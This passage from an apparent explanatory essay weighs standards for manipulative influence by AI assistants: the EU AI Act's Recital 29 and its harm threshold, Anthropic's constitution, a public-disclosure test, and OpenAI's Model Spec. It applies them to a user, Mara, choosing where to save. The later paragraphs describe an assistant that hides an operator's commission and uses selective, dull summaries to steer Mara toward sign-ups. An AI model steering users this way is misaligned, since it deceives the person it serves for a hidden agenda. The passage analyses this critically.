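Recital 29, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the article, describes two ways a technique can undermine someone's choice. The person may be unaware of it, or may be aware of it and still be deceived or unable to control or resist it. On this reading, an influence can be unacceptable even if the person notices it, which agrees with the verdict on the guilt trip. The sum is acceptable because arithmetic is not a manipulative technique and improves Mara's ability to make an informed decision. The recital also states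 that ordinary lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The requirement of significant harm excludes most of Mara's cases from the ban. The hidden commission leaves her better off, and the temporary rate costs her about $25 in the first year. It is less clear whether $25 each from a million customers would count as significant harm to a group. Other laws on consumer protection and financial advice may cover what the ban leaves out, so a practice isn't legitimate just because the ban doesn't cover it.

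Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, sets a stricter standard that doesn't depend on harm. The January 2026 version says Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and good arguments, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Its rule of thumb is that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

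De Marco and Douglas discuss a similar standard for governments, under which a nudger must be willing to defend a nudge in public. They point out that this willingness does not help the target notice the nudge. The test's advantage is that the influencer can apply it before acting, without knowing how watchful or tired the other person is. The teacher passes easily, while an assistant instructed to hide a commission should fail. But an assistant whose operator never told it about the commission has nothing to feel uncomfortable about, so the test must also apply to the operator.

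Willingness to disclose influence doesn't make it legitimate, either. Mara's brother would readily admit that he is trying to make her feel guilty. *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* argues that a nudge isn't necessarily acceptable because it satisfies the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, the source of the governmental version of the disclosure test. Anthropic's separate ban on exploiting psychological weaknesses is meant to cover illegitimate influence that passes the disclosure test.

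The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, barred models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Its examples of steering included concealing relevant facts and emphasising them selectively. The dull one-line summaries fit that description very well, except that the agenda behind them is the operator's. Under the Spec, models should also follow the intentions of both developers and users, but in Mara's conversation the operator wants sign-ups, while Mara wants to know where her savings will earn the most.
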